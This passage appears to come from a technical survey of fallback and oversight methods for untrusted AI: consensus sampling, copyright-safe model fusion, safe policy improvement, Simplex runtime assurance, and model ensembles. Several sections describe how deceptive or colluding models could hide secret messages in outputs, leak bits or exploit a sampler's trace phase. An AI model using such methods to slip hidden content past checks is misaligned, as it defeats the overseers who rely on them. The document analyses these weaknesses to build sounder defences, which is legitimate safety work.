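Short and tightly specified answers avoid most of the problem. If each model gives a firm yes or no, the models that agree overlap completely. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards one standard distribution. For instance, a small model that is unlikely to plant anything harmful could write the text, while larger models supply short hints or check the result. Kalai and colleagues have not tested these designs.

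They also describe a variant that multiplies every acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. With L = 1, the sampler in the example would always accept A and B and still never accept C, so the chance of abstaining after three rounds would fall from 12.5 to 2.7 per cent. However, the risk bound would double, and the untrusted models could leak one more bit.

### The connection with the minimum rule

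The choice of s determines how many models can block an output. The next table gives the results of one round of the example for each possible s.

| s | A | B | C | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

When s is 3, the sampler accepts everything and is no safer than picking a model at random. When s is 1, the probability that it returns a given output is the lowest probability any model gives that output. The risk bound then holds even if only one model is safe, but any single model can make the sampler abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others produce.

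With one round and an s of 1, consensus sampling uses the same minimum rule as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, but abstains where the imitator would query. The imitator learns from each query, whereas consensus sampling keeps its models fixed and equally weighted, so a prompt that often causes abstention will continue to do so at the same rate.

### Origins in copyright protection

Kalai and colleagues adapted their method from work on a problem with no malicious models. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to train a model on copyrighted works without having it reproduce them. They split the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. Their main algorithm, CP-Δ, then combines the models q₁ and q₂ into

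p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

where Z is the overlap of the two models. This is the distribution that consensus sampling would produce with an s of 1 and unlimited rounds. For any work, one of the two models has never seen it and would reproduce it only by accident. The combined model is at most 1/Z times as likely to do so. Vyas and colleagues call a model *near access-free* if it stays within a set number of bits of a model that never had access to the work, where each bit allows a factor of two.

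Suppose each of two models recites a different memorised work half the time, and otherwise both write from the same distribution of original texts. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities for each text removes both memorised works, because each has zero probability under the other model. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.5, which is the overlap between the models. Dividing by this overlap makes them sum to 1 again, so the combined model writes only original texts and never copies either work.

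A second algorithm, CP-k, starts from any model, including one trained on all the data. It rejects an output and draws another if the model gives that output more than 2^k times the probability that either of the two separately trained models does. Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after adding many copies of two extra images that stood in for copyrighted works. The ordinary model reproduced both. With k set to 500, CP-k rejected 3.5 per cent of the model's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy.

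Vyas and colleagues estimate that, even with a guarantee that allows a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the chance of copying an image exactly would be far below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The same reasoning applies to their test with language models, in which they combined two models token by token. For models with 350 million parameters, the average bound was 0.228 bits per token, about 7 per cent of the unpredictability (entropy) of the next token. If every token were average, the bound for a passage of 100 tokens would allow a factor of more than seven million. The chance of writing a particular passage of that length by accident is less than one in 10⁹⁰, so the factor hardly matters for copyright. But if a safe model would introduce a security flaw once in a million programs, the same factor would raise the bound on the flaw's probability above 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

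### Combining models one token at a time

Calculating the minimum over every possible text is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues suggested applying CP-Δ to each token in turn. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found that this protects poorly. They tested a version that multiplies the two models' probabilities, takes the square root and rescales.

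The rescaling causes the problem. Suppose model 2 has memorised a passage and gives each next token in it a probability of 0.99, while model 1 gives that token and four others a probability of 0.2 each. The combined model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.83. Over 20 tokens, it would reproduce the passage about 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in 10¹⁴ for model 1 alone. If the system always picks the most likely token, as in the study's main experiments, it reproduces the passage every time. The minimum rule has the same weakness if it rescales after each token, since it would give the memorised token a probability of 0.95. To keep the original guarantee, it would have to stop whenever the models disagreed, so it would almost never finish a text.

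Abad and colleagues propose CP-Fuse, which tracks the probability of the whole text so far under each model. If the text has become much more probable under model 2 than under model 1, CP-Fuse gives more weight to model 1 for the next token, and may use only model 1. This prevents either model from determining a long passage by itself.

They tested CP-Fuse under deliberately difficult conditions. They split each dataset into two sets of 3,000 examples and trained one model on each set for 50 epochs, so that both models memorised nearly everything. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of training examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the longest 5 per cent of exact copies for examples from one of the two sets.

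| Method | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these examples | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| CP-Δ, token by token | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model trained only on the other set | 43 | 42 | 26 |

CP-Fuse's reduction in copying ranges from about 21-fold for code to 48-fold for stories. On stories, it copied hardly more than a model that had never seen the examples. Quality did not noticeably decline. CP-Fuse solved 47 per cent of the problems in one programming test, while the original models solved 42 and 43 per cent, and its stories were about as fluent as theirs.

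CP-Fuse has the advantage that it never abstains. But it is an approximation supported by experiments, and it has no bound like the one for consensus sampling. It also assumes that no protected work appears in both sets. Abad and colleagues did not test it against a model that sets its probabilities to cause harm.

Even the full guarantee of near access-freeness covers only one prompt at a time. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that a near access-free model can let a user recover a training text word for word through a fixed series of prompts, each of which reveals a few more bits. He also proves that CP-Δ can fail on a single prompt. With some training methods, the combined model recites a work when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. He constructed these cases for the proofs, and he accepts that near access-freeness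 may still be useful in many natural settings. Consensus sampling is also weaker over repeated prompts, because the permitted leakage and risk add up.

### Two small tests

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on random strings of 64 bits. Of the two safe sources, one produced every string with equal probability, and the other set each bit to 1 with a probability of 52 per cent. An unsafe source included a secret message of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits in every string, and any string with that message counted as unsafe. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5, with s set to 2. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were so narrow that they barely show on the paper's graph.

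As the theory predicts, the sampler suppressed longer messages more strongly, and a higher R reduced abstention. For a 16-bit message, the exact formula gives an abstention rate of about 56 per cent after one round and 6 per cent after five, while the chance of returning the message stays below one in 10,000. The method does not suppress a one-bit message, because the safe sources also produce it about half the time. By the same formula, roughly 70 per cent of the sampler's answers would contain it, slightly more than if the system picked a source at random. The risk bound still holds, because it only limits the risk to a level close to that of the safe sources.

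The other test used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available image-generation model. For each of 30 short prompts, two sources generated ordinary images, and a third generated images that looked no different but hid a fictitious 20-digit card number. The value of s was again 2. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
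| Source picked at random | 0% [0–12] | 33% [17–53] |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% [20–56] | 0% [0–12] |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% [10–42] | 0% [0–12] |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% [2–27] | 0% [0–12] |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% [0–12] | 0% [0–12] |

The 33 per cent follows from the design, which made one source in three unsafe, and is not a measurement. With only 30 prompts, the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per cent.

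Kalai and colleagues call this test a "sanity check" rather than a benchmark because the unsafe source was easy to catch. For any prompt and key, it assigned probability 1 to the image it was about to produce and 0 to every other. A more careful attacker would spread the probability over many images.

The test was also easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. With complete overlap, theory predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent for the four values of R, all within the measured intervals. Separately trained models would overlap less, perhaps so little that the sampler would hardly ever return an image, and neither test examined that case.

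### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it looks back at the rejected outputs in what the paper calls the trace phase:

1. Keep the s rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance, or all of them if there are fewer than s.
2. For each one, add up the k − s highest probabilities that the models give it.
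3. Return the output with the highest sum.

This last step lets untrusted models influence the output in a way that consensus sampling prevents. With three models and an s of 2, the sum in step 2 is just the highest probability. In the example about the client, model 3 gives C a probability of 0.9, while the highest probabilities for A and B are 0.5 and 0.6. C is therefore chosen whenever it is among the two outputs kept, which happens if at least two of the three rejected outputs were C.

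The trace phase begins with probability 12.5 per cent and, when it does, returns C about 65 per cent of the time. Reliable Consensus Sampling therefore reveals the other client's contract in about 8 per cent of cases, although models 1 and 2 would never reveal it. Ordinary consensus sampling would abstain in those cases.

The paper's own bound allows for this:

risk ≤ R × μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U)

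where U is the set of unsafe outputs, μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models and ρ(U) is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is the whole 8 per cent. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is greater than zero. But Z can be positive and still far too small. For the text with 1,000 choices, Z is about 10⁻¹⁰ in the worst case, so even after a thousand rounds (1 − Z)^R is practically 1. The risk is then about that of the trace phase, for which the paper proves no useful limit.

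The experiments seem to favour the new method by a wide margin. They used probability distributions from three Qwen language models as the safe models and altered versions of these as the unsafe ones, with 8,000 repetitions. The main measure was the "safe rate", the share of final responses that came from a safe model. Abstentions lowered this rate just as answers from unsafe models did. The share of answers from unsafe models is therefore 100 per cent minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

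| Setting | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 16% | 12% | 73% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 68% | 32% | 0% |

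The reliable version answered every prompt, and a larger share of its answers came from safe models. But for the same number of prompts, it also returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models when those models were a minority or colluded. Which method is better depends on whether a missing answer does as much damage as a bad one. It might for a chatbot that helps with homework, but it is very unlikely to for a system that writes security software.

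The safe rate is also a poor measure of harm. An unsafe model may propose a harmless output that the safe models would also have produced, as when model 3 proposes B, and consensus sampling is right to accept it. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues limits how often the sampler returns harmful outputs, not how often it returns outputs proposed by an unsafe model. So the low safe rate of consensus sampling under collusion does not contradict the theorem.

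*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a compromise in which the system flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. In the example, this would reduce the chance of returning C to about 4 per cent. Letting a trusted reference policy answer instead would reduce it much further. The bound would keep the same form, with ρ(U) equal to the reference policy's risk. If the sales representative answers whenever the three rounds fail, and reveals a contract by mistake once in a thousand replies, the client always gets a reply and receives C about once in 8,000 cases.

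## Choosing between a trained policy and a trusted baseline

Before a trained policy acts, a company can also choose between it and a reference policy, which researchers call the *baseline* in this setting. Suppose the company's current email program deals with clients acceptably, and a newly trained policy looks likely to sell more. The company can test the new policy on a record of the old program's emails and keep the old program unless the new policy passes. The test needs no queries because the record already exists, but a good new policy will often fail if the record is short.

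### One candidate, tested once

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum level of performance, the floor, and an error rate δ. The probability that their algorithm returns a policy that is truly below the floor is at most δ. It works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
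2. Search the training set for the policy that looks best among those likely to pass the test. This is the only candidate.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average return.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

The test set shows what happened under the baseline, so the third step needs a correction called *importance sampling*. It multiplies the return of each episode by

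∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the candidate, π_b is the baseline, and the product runs over the actions aₜ and situations sₜ in the episode. Episodes that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline count for more.

For example, suppose the old program offers a discount in a random half of its emails, and the candidate would offer one in 90 per cent. Each email is an episode, with a return of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. Emails with a discount get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

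| Emails in the test set | Number | Sales | Weight | Weighted sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a discount | 400 | 200 | 1.8 | 360 |
| Without a discount | 400 | 120 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Total | 800 | 320 | | 384 |

The old program made a sale with 40 per cent of its emails, so the company sets the floor at 0.40. The candidate's estimate is 384/800 = 0.48. The weighted returns have a standard deviation of about 0.77, which gives a standard error of 0.027. The 95 per cent lower bound is therefore about 0.435, and the candidate passes. With 100 test emails in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 0.48, but the bound would be 0.35, so the company would keep the old program.

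This calculation uses a t-test, which assumes that the average of many weighted returns roughly follows a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues also tried a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, and a concentration inequality, which doesn't assume a bell curve. The concentration inequality is much more cautious. In the example, it gives a bound of at best 0.387, so the candidate fails. The company would need just over 1,000 test emails for the candidate to pass.

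Their experiments showed a similar pattern. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task, the test based on the concentration inequality never approved a new policy after 50 episodes but did after 900. An incremental version that used the bootstrap could improve the policy after as few as 50 episodes. With an allowed error rate of 5 per cent, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the Mountain Car tests wrongly approved a policy. The researchers found no such errors in a small grid world or in a simulation of online advertising based on a large company's data.

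### Testing many candidates on the same data

Suppose the company instead tests two bad candidates on the same 800 emails. Each has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10 per cent. With 20 bad candidates and independent tests, it can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A larger test set does not prevent this if each test still allows a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad candidate. The risk also grows, though more slowly, when developers adjust a failed candidate and test it again on the same data.

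Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem within one round by evaluating only one candidate on the test set. They also describe a version that collects new data and repeats the procedure, and originally stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k rounds. With a δ of 5 per cent, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent at 20 rounds and so gives no assurance. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues also reused old test data when choosing later candidates. This weakens the guarantee after the first change of policy, but they preferred it because the test set keeps growing.

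A company comparing 20 candidates can allow each test a 0.25 per cent chance of error, which keeps the total within 5 per cent. In the example, the t-test bound then falls to 0.404, so the candidate only just passes. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. More candidates pass this way, but the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can exceed 5 per cent.

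Recent methods can choose a policy and test it on the same data. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when it narrows down the candidates, so that the choice depends less on accidents of the data, and then calculates corrected bounds for all the remaining candidates together. If none passes, it returns the baseline. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar test to best-of-n sampling from a language model. It estimates how much each value of n improves on a single response, and falls back to n = 1 unless the lower bound on the improvement is positive for some larger n. Both guarantees are asymptotic, so they may fail for a small dataset.

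Even a perfect test of average returns can miss rare disasters. Suppose the candidate sends the company's price list to a competitor once in 100,000 emails, and the old program never does. The old program's data contains no examples of this action, so importance sampling in effect gives it the lowest possible return. This is pessimistic, but the action is so rare that it barely lowers the average, and the candidate still passes. A company that fears a particular event needs to give it a very large negative return or test for it separately.

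Long episodes are also a problem because the weights multiply. If an episode has 20 emails that all offer a discount, its weight is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reduces the variation in the estimate by adding a learned estimate of the returns. In its Mountain Car experiment, this led to much larger improvements than importance sampling alone, which could not be used to approve policies very different from the current one.

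### Following the baseline where data are scarce

A test of the whole policy cannot accept a candidate's good ideas and reject its bad ones. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decide separately for each *state-action pair*, which is a situation together with one action available in it. Their method counts how often each pair occurs in the record and compares the count with a threshold N:

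- If the pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy gives the action the same probability as the baseline does.
- All the remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

The table shows the rule applied, with N = 10, to 120 complaints about late deliveries. The last three columns give the probability of each action under an ordinary learner, under baseline bootstrapping, and under a variant that may give a rarely tried action less probability than the baseline does but never more.

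| Reply | Times tried | Estimated value | Baseline | Ordinary learner | Baseline bootstrapping | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 60 | 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refund | 36 | 0.7 | 30% | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| Voucher | 12 | 0.4 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Free upgrade | 6 | 0.95 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Call from a manager | 6 | 0.2 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The ordinary learner would offer everyone a free upgrade based on six cases. Baseline bootstrapping moves most of the probability to the refund, which is supported by 36 cases, and offers upgrades no more often than before. Laroche and colleagues compare this to KWIK learning, with the baseline answering whenever the learner is too uncertain to answer. The baseline here is a program whose probabilities the learner can copy, so no one has to spend time providing these answers.

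The guarantee applies to the main rule and not to the variant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by no more than

[4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / δ)] − G

where V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that the record predicts. A higher N makes the first term smaller but leaves less room for improvement.

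The bound is far too loose for practical values of N. Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a γ of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With an N of 10 and a δ of 5 per cent, the bound's first term is about 181, although no policy could lose more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each state-action pair that the learner treats as well tested.

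Baseline bootstrapping performed much better in experiments than the bound suggests. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets for the grid and measured the average performance of the worst 1 per cent of the resulting policies. The ordinary learner beat the baseline on average but fairly often learned a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a large dataset, because actions the baseline rarely took could appear only once or twice in the data. Both forms of baseline bootstrapping almost always matched or beat the baseline on the worst 1 per cent measure, though the main rule fell slightly below it when N was low and the dataset contained only ten episodes. The variant did better than the main rule despite having no guarantee.

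The results depend heavily on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated worlds with 50 states, a poor baseline was so easy to beat that the ordinary learner was both safer and better on average. Baseline bootstrapping was too cautious there when data were scarce. With a very good baseline, only the two forms of baseline bootstrapping were safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Baseline bootstrapping also assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a random policy collected them instead, neither form was completely safe with 20 or fewer episodes and an N of 10 or less.

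A neural network rarely meets the same state twice, so for a simulated helicopter Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the record contained. An ordinary network trained on the record flew much worse than the baseline. With baseline bootstrapping, the network beat the baseline's average performance for any N of at least 1, and its performance on the worst 10 per cent of runs for any N of at least 8. Like the familiarity check of Plaut and colleagues, this method needs a distance measure that suits the task. Straight-line distance worked for the helicopter's position and speed but may not work for emails.

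Later work has tried to make the method waste less data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a softer constraint and reports better safety and average performance. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to get more from the same data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines policy improvement with a *shield*, which restricts the policy to actions that meet a safety requirement. According to the paper, the theoretical guarantee still requires a substantial amount of data.

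In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the theory to neural networks that keep collecting data as they learn. They prove that performance keeps improving if each update stays close enough to the current policy and the learned world model is accurate enough. Their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods on a set of Atari games. However, each updated policy is compared with the one before it rather than with a fixed, trusted baseline.

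### A verified controller behind a complex one

The methods above choose a policy from recorded data before it goes into use. Engineers of aircraft and other machines often need a fallback that can take over during operation, and many use the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. A *decision module* passes on the complex controller's commands while they are safe and otherwise switches to the simple controller.

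*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

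A flight controller's command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is right. The decision module therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft safe afterwards. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is new and complex, and the secondary controller uses Boeing 747 rules that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

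The switch to the trusted baseline has to happen before anything has gone visibly wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule, and *recoverable* if the simple controller, which serves as the baseline, can keep every later state admissible too. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

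A car moving at speed v that can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 30 metres per second, braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres, so a car 60 metres from a wall is recoverable. But if the complex controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for another tenth of a second, the car will be 57.0 metres from the wall and need 57.4 metres to stop. A decision module that checks ten times a second therefore has to reject that command at 60 metres. Designers usually allow for this by shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move between two checks.

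Calculating the whole recoverable region is often impractical for a complicated machine. A decision module can instead simulate the simple controller from the state each command would lead to, and check that the machine reaches a condition it can maintain indefinitely. For example, a ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated recovery gets longer.

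*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to machines that use large pretrained models. The paper requires the simple controller only to maintain or recover safety, even if it can't do the complex controller's job. For example, a delivery robot's fallback may stop the robot without delivering anything.

Simplex's decision module checks where each command leads, whereas a model set relies on disagreement between its models. Simplex's guarantee therefore holds for any complex controller, including a deceptive model. But designers have to define harm in advance and predict the machine's movements accurately. They can do that for a car and a wall, but nobody can write an equation for which emails would leave a client relationship recoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original design protects only against faults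 in the complex controller, so the decision module and the simple controller must run correctly.

### When falling back is itself unsafe

Most guarantees for model sets assume that a query is harmless, and Kosoy's 2021 sketch makes this assumption explicitly. Simplex shows that the assumption holds only if the reference policy can recover from the current state and the right answer arrives while recovery is still possible.

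A trusted policy's good record is little evidence of how it will perform in states it would never have reached on its own. A driver with a perfect record, for example, may not be able to recover a car that a learner hands over halfway through a skid. Cohen and Hutter's agent can leave its mentor in a similar position. The best available remedy is to restrict the learner to states from which the fallback demonstrably works, as the Boeing 777's designers did. If nobody can verify the fallback in advance, the system can check it during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

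When the reference policy is a person, she can practise taking over from the states the learner is likely to hand her. With high-confidence policy improvement, the baseline never has to take over in a situation the candidate created, provided the company switches policies only between episodes.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the danger from another aircraft and radioed three times for him to recover, but the student could not hear him and the instructor could not control the jet himself. During the third call an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

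A system that queries a person should allow for the whole delay:

time to notice + time to answer + time to act < time until the state is no longer recoverable

If a driver takes two seconds to respond, the car in the earlier example travels another 60 metres before it brakes, so it has to query her at least 116 metres from the wall. If it can't query that early, an automatic fallback can act first and a person can decide what to do next. A car can slow down before it queries the driver, and an aeroplane can circle. The system should query immediately only if it can already wait safely.

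A reference policy can miss dangers. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). According to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, but deferring to the agent made the car less safe.

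A wrong answer can also do lasting damage to a learner. If each model predicts with certainty, as in Kosoy's sketch, one wrong answer eliminates the true model. Models that allow for occasional mistakes by the reference policy lose less weight after a single error. To protect the decision itself, a designer can make permission harder to obtain than refusal. For example, a car that has stopped because it may have seen a school bus could require two people to confirm that there is none before it moves, but only one to keep it stopped. This takes more time and more queries, and it fails if both people make the same mistake, for instance because they see the same poor video.

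A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many systems stop to wait for help at the same time, a question Christiano had raised. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the late answers added to the congestion. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on until the company suspended the service.

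As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is about eight people's work, so a staff of 12 can easily keep up. During a power cut, each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 1,440 queries an hour, so each car waits about 37 minutes for an answer, and nearly nine in ten cars are stopped at any moment. A low average query rate, which most of the theorems guarantee, does not prevent these delays if an unfamiliar event affects every system at once.

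The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An event that creates a need for help can therefore also make help unavailable. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled cars blocked one another, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This would be difficult for a remote service that treats each car separately.

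Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in an interview reported by Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). California's regulator said it was drafting rules on how responsive remote drivers must be. Extra staff would help with a backlog but not with a failed network, so each car also needs its own fallback, such as pulling over clear of the junction. An operator could also apply one answer to many cars, so that once somebody has confirmed that the traffic lights in a district are out, the other cars there don't need to send requests.

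Waymo chose a similar approach, saying it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, but the company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and a car that crosses without one relies entirely on its own software. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same news report that regulators should require some proof that the cars could also handle an earthquake.

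## Building the set from neural networks: diversity, shared errors and compute

A system built on a model set uses its fallback only when the models disagree. In theory, the set contains every plausible model, so at least one should disagree when others make a dangerous mistake. Nobody can list every plausible neural network, so developers train a few and hope that they don't all make the same dangerous mistake.

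### From a posterior to a handful of networks

A Bayesian learner would give a posterior weight to every setting of a network's parameters and average all their predictions. An ensemble instead averages the predictions of the k settings that training finds, each with a weight of 1/k. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes this as approximating the posterior by a mixture of delta functions, which puts all the probability on k points.

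*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) defends this on the grounds that an average can be accurate without a faithful copy of the posterior. Training from different random starting points leads to different solutions, and *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found in experiments that these solutions also make different predictions. Methods that need less compute create variants of one trained network, for example by switching off random parts of it. These variants can have quite different parameters but still make similar predictions.

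However, *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that ordinary ensemble training leaves out the random noise that would make the networks samples from the posterior. This may do little harm to averaged predictions, but it matters for a model set. Suppose an honest model has 1 per cent of the posterior weight. A Bayesian top set with an α of 0.001 would include it. But if each training run has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, an ensemble of five networks has only a 4.9 per cent chance of including it.

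The members can also all learn the same function. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* says this is often desirable, because a true posterior also concentrates when the data leave only one good explanation. But the members may instead agree because the training method favours one of several good explanations, and we cannot tell which has happened from their outputs alone.

### Six ways to make the members differ

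Suppose the sales representative gave discounts only to polite clients with large accounts, and every other client was impolite and had a small account. Her records then fit two rules equally well, one that gives discounts to large accounts and one that gives them to polite clients. She follows the first, but the second may be easier for a network to learn.

*Independent seeds* vary the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The data, the network's design and the training method stay the same. If politeness is much easier to learn, all the members will probably learn it.

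*Resampled data* gives each member its own random draw from the emails, with replacement. A draw as large as the original set leaves out about 37 per cent of the emails, so with five members only about one email in ten appears in all five draws. But large accounts and politeness go together in every draw, so resampling does not separate the two rules.

*Separate partitions* divide the records so that each email is used to train only one member. Vyas and colleagues divided their data this way to keep each copyrighted work out of one of their models. With five partitions, a single forged email can corrupt only one member, but each member learns from a fifth of the data. A pattern that runs through all the records still reaches every member.

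*Several output heads* are separate final layers on one network, and only those layers vary. If the shared layers discard the size of the account, no head can recover it.

*Low-rank adapters* let ensemble members share one pretrained base, whose parameters stay fixed. Each member adds a small correction to the base's large tables of numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table W, the member uses W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. The correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The members share everything the base learned, including its mistakes. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024), five members built on the language model Mistral-7B also shared a training penalty that treated the pretrained model as the prior and so pulled every member back towards the base. The earlier experiments with reward models showed that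 members with a common base tend to overrate the same outputs.

*Training members to disagree* uses extra emails for which nobody has recorded the representative's decision. The members minimise

error on the labelled emails − λ × disagreement on the unlabelled emails

where λ sets how much disagreement is worth. Two members can do well on this by learning one rule each. They will then disagree about a rude client with a large account, and the system will query the representative. The data, the network's design and usually the pretrained base can stay the same.

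Ensemble members have to disagree in their outputs. Swapping two units inside a network changes its parameters but not the function it computes, so pushing members' parameters apart may not make their outputs differ. *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) therefore measures diversity between the functions the members compute.

Disagreement training works only if the unlabelled emails include cases where the rules give different answers. It cannot expose a deceptive model if none of those emails contains the model's trigger. If λ is too high, the members will disagree even about clear emails, and the representative will have to answer the queries this causes.

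### What the members cost

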